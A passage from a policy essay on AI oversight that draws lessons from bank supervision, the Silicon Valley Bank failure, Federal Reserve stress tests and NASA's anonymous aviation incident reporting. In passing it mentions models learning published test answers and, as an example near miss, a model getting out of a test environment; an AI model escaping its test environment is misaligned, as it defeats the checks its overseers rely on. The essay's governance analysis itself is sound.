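She disagrees most clearly with the idea in Deeks's earlier "Secrecy Surrogates" that technology companies can check the government. The companies are pressing the government to adopt AI and warning it against regulation. Deeks herself writes that they might be careless or untruthful about their training data. By the time of the panel, Deeks had become more pessimistic too, because the companies seemed less interested in ethics than when she started writing.

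### Bank examiners

Bank supervision may be a better model than intelligence oversight, because it already deals with private companies that have secrets and lawyers. Examiners from the Federal Reserve and other agencies read a bank's internal records, rate its condition and tell it what to fix. The ratings and findings are confidential, and the bank generally can't publish them. The usual justification is that news of a bad rating could start the run on deposits that examiners are trying to prevent.

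The Federal Reserve also runs a yearly stress test, which calculates how much each large bank would lose in an imaginary recession, and publishes each bank's results by name. *Results for Banks under the Severely Adverse Scenario* (Federal Reserve, 2026) found that the 32 banks tested that year could absorb nearly $708 billion in losses. Their combined capital ratio, which compares their own funds with their risky assets, would fall from 12.8% to a low of 11.2%.

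Silicon Valley Bank shows what can go wrong with confidential supervision. The bank failed on 10 March 2023, a day after depositors withdrew more than $40 billion. Depositors couldn't see the supervisors' open findings about the bank. There were 31, about three times as many as at similar banks, according to Blockworks' *Supervision Board Says Fed Dropped the Ball on SVB Oversight*.

In a review published seven weeks later, the Federal Reserve blamed the bank's managers first but also criticized the examiners. According to its *Key Takeaways*, the bank grew from $71 billion in assets to over $211 billion between 2019 and 2021, and its good ratings from when it was smaller made a downgrade harder. Examiners noticed weaknesses in how it handled rising interest rates in 2020, 2021 and 2022, but issued no formal finding until November 2022. They were planning to lower the relevant rating when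 the bank collapsed. The examiners had access and legal power but spent too long collecting evidence. An AI regulator could easily make the same mistake with a company whose models had outgrown their last assessment.

Publishing the findings might have helped, but it might only have made depositors run sooner. AI regulation doesn't have this problem, since customers who abandon an unsafe model don't make it more dangerous. The main reason for secrecy in AI is to keep information from attackers, who gain little from learning that a developer has 31 open findings if the details stay hidden. An AI regulator could therefore publish more than a bank regulator does, including the number of findings against each company and how long the company has left them open.

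Industry-wide totals are less useful. *Large bank ratings improve under revised Fed review system* (Campbell, 2026) reported that about 80% of banks with more than $100 billion in assets counted as well managed in June 2026, a sharp rise from 2024. The Federal Reserve had changed its rating system in the meantime, so readers can't tell from the total alone whether the banks had improved or the standard had dropped.

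After Silicon Valley Bank failed, the Federal Reserve (2023) published more than two dozen confidential documents with its review, including examination reports and warnings to the bank. It said the public interest outweighed the need for confidentiality. The staff who wrote the review were judging their own employer, but according to the Federal Reserve's *Preface* (2023), they hadn't supervised the bank and could read internal messages and interview colleagues.

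People have argued about the causes ever since. The 2023 review partly blamed looser rules and a less assertive style of supervision. A witness before the House Oversight Committee (2023) thought examiners had drifted into something like management consulting and needed to focus on basic financial risks. Bowman wanted an outside review, and the Federal Reserve eventually hired the firm Starling to do one. In September 2026 she announced that Starling had found a "culture of risk aversion" among the staff and had concluded that the 2018 changes to banking rules did not cause the delay, according to NBC Palm Springs' *Federal Reserve Review Finds Supervisors Missed Warning Signs Before SVB Collapse* (2026). Senator Elizabeth Warren said the review appeared to "rewrite history". The full report wasn't public when Bowman summarised it, and the preliminary version mostly reassessed three earlier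 government reviews, according to Campbell's *SVB report explores existing record, leaves new insights for later* (2026).

The documents released in 2023 let outsiders compare both official accounts with what examiners wrote at the time, though they haven't settled the argument. The Federal Reserve released them by choice and called the circumstances exceptional. An AI law could require a similar release after any serious accident, omitting only details useful to attackers.

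The stress test raises a different question about how much those being tested should know beforehand. Bank groups sued in December 2024 to learn more about the test and have more say in it. On 30 September 2026 the Federal Reserve (2026) approved changes meant to make it more transparent. The public will be able to comment each year on the imaginary recession and on major changes to the calculations. The vote was six to one, according to 鲍's Chinese-language news report, *美联储6比1投票通过压力测试改革*. Michael Barr, who had led the 2023 review, voted against the changes and warned that they would significantly weaken the test.

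An AI regulator has a better reason to keep its test tasks secret than a bank regulator has to keep its recession scenarios secret. A bank that knows the scenario in advance still has to hold real capital, even if it finds ways to need less of it, whereas a model trained on published tasks may have learned only the answers.

### Aviation incident reports

In December 1974 a TWA airliner descended too early on its approach to Dulles airport and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people on board. A United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident weeks before. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning hadn't reached pilots at other airlines.

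The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates flying, started a reporting scheme in 1975. It received no reports in six months, according to AOPA, the association of aircraft owners and pilots. The airline pilots' union said the regulator couldn't receive the reports itself, so NASA took over the job in 1976.

NASA's *ASRS Program Briefing* describes how the system works:

1. A pilot, mechanic or air traffic controller describes an incident or hazard.
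2. Two analysts read the report within five working days. If the danger is urgent, they alert whoever can fix it, without naming the reporter.
3. For reports that need closer study, an analyst may phone the reporter with questions.
4. NASA removes the names and other identifying details, returns the part of the form with the reporter's name on it as proof of filing, and destroys the original.
5. The anonymous record goes into a database that anyone can search.

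People who file reports get some protection from punishment. The FAA may still find that a pilot broke a rule, but it won't fine her or suspend her licence if the violation was accidental, she reported it within ten days, and she has no other violation in the past five years. Crimes and accidents don't qualify. By the end of 2023 NASA had received more than two million reports and sent out 7,436 alerts. NASA says it has never revealed the identity of anyone who filed a report, although it made that claim when it had about 1.4 million reports.

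The system can't force anyone to fix a problem, and NASA (2017) says it isn't meant for whistleblowing, accountability or enforcement. It finds problems that honest people are willing to describe. An AI version could collect near misses from engineers, such as a model getting out of a test environment or someone switching off a safeguard by mistake, but it couldn't replace a legal duty on companies to report serious incidents.

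Removing names works well in aviation because NASA receives so many reports (106,087 in 2023 alone). There are only a handful of frontier AI developers, so readers could often guess the company, and sometimes the engineer. An AI reporting system could make this harder by also taking reports from the many businesses that build products on these models, and by publishing similar cases together. Unlike a pilot's report of a confusing chart, a report of a working jailbreak could help criminals, so the public record should describe the general lesson at once and the technical details only after a fix.

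The AI Incident Reporting Act would send companies' reports to the Commerce Department, the same department that restricted Anthropic's models in June 2026. Companies would have to report, so the department would probably have more success getting reports than the FAA did in 1975. But engineers might tell an independent body things their employers' lawyers would leave out of a company report.

### Which model fits which secrets

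The four kinds of AI information need different treatment:

| Information | Closest model | What can stay secret | What should become public |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model weights and training methods | Bank examination on the company's premises | The weights, code and methods | Which models exist, with the number and age of open findings against each developer |
| Dangerous-capability tests | Bank stress tests | Current tasks, prompts and working attacks | The result for each named model, and old tasks once they are safe |
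| Security weaknesses and incidents | Aviation reporting, with a separate legal duty on companies | Reporters' names, and flaws that nobody has fixed | The lesson, then the details after a fix |
| Rules and thresholds | The published rules of the stress test | At most, technical details that would reveal what an intelligence service knows | Everything else |

Bank-style examination also best suits a developer's internal use of its models, because examiners can keep watching after a test ends. Reports from engineers would help examiners decide where to look.

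Oversight on the intelligence model then has a much narrower scope. It covers the NSA's own tasks, any detailed threshold, what the government knows about foreign attempts to steal model weights, and security agencies' own use of AI. Deeks's warning also applies most directly to these secrets.
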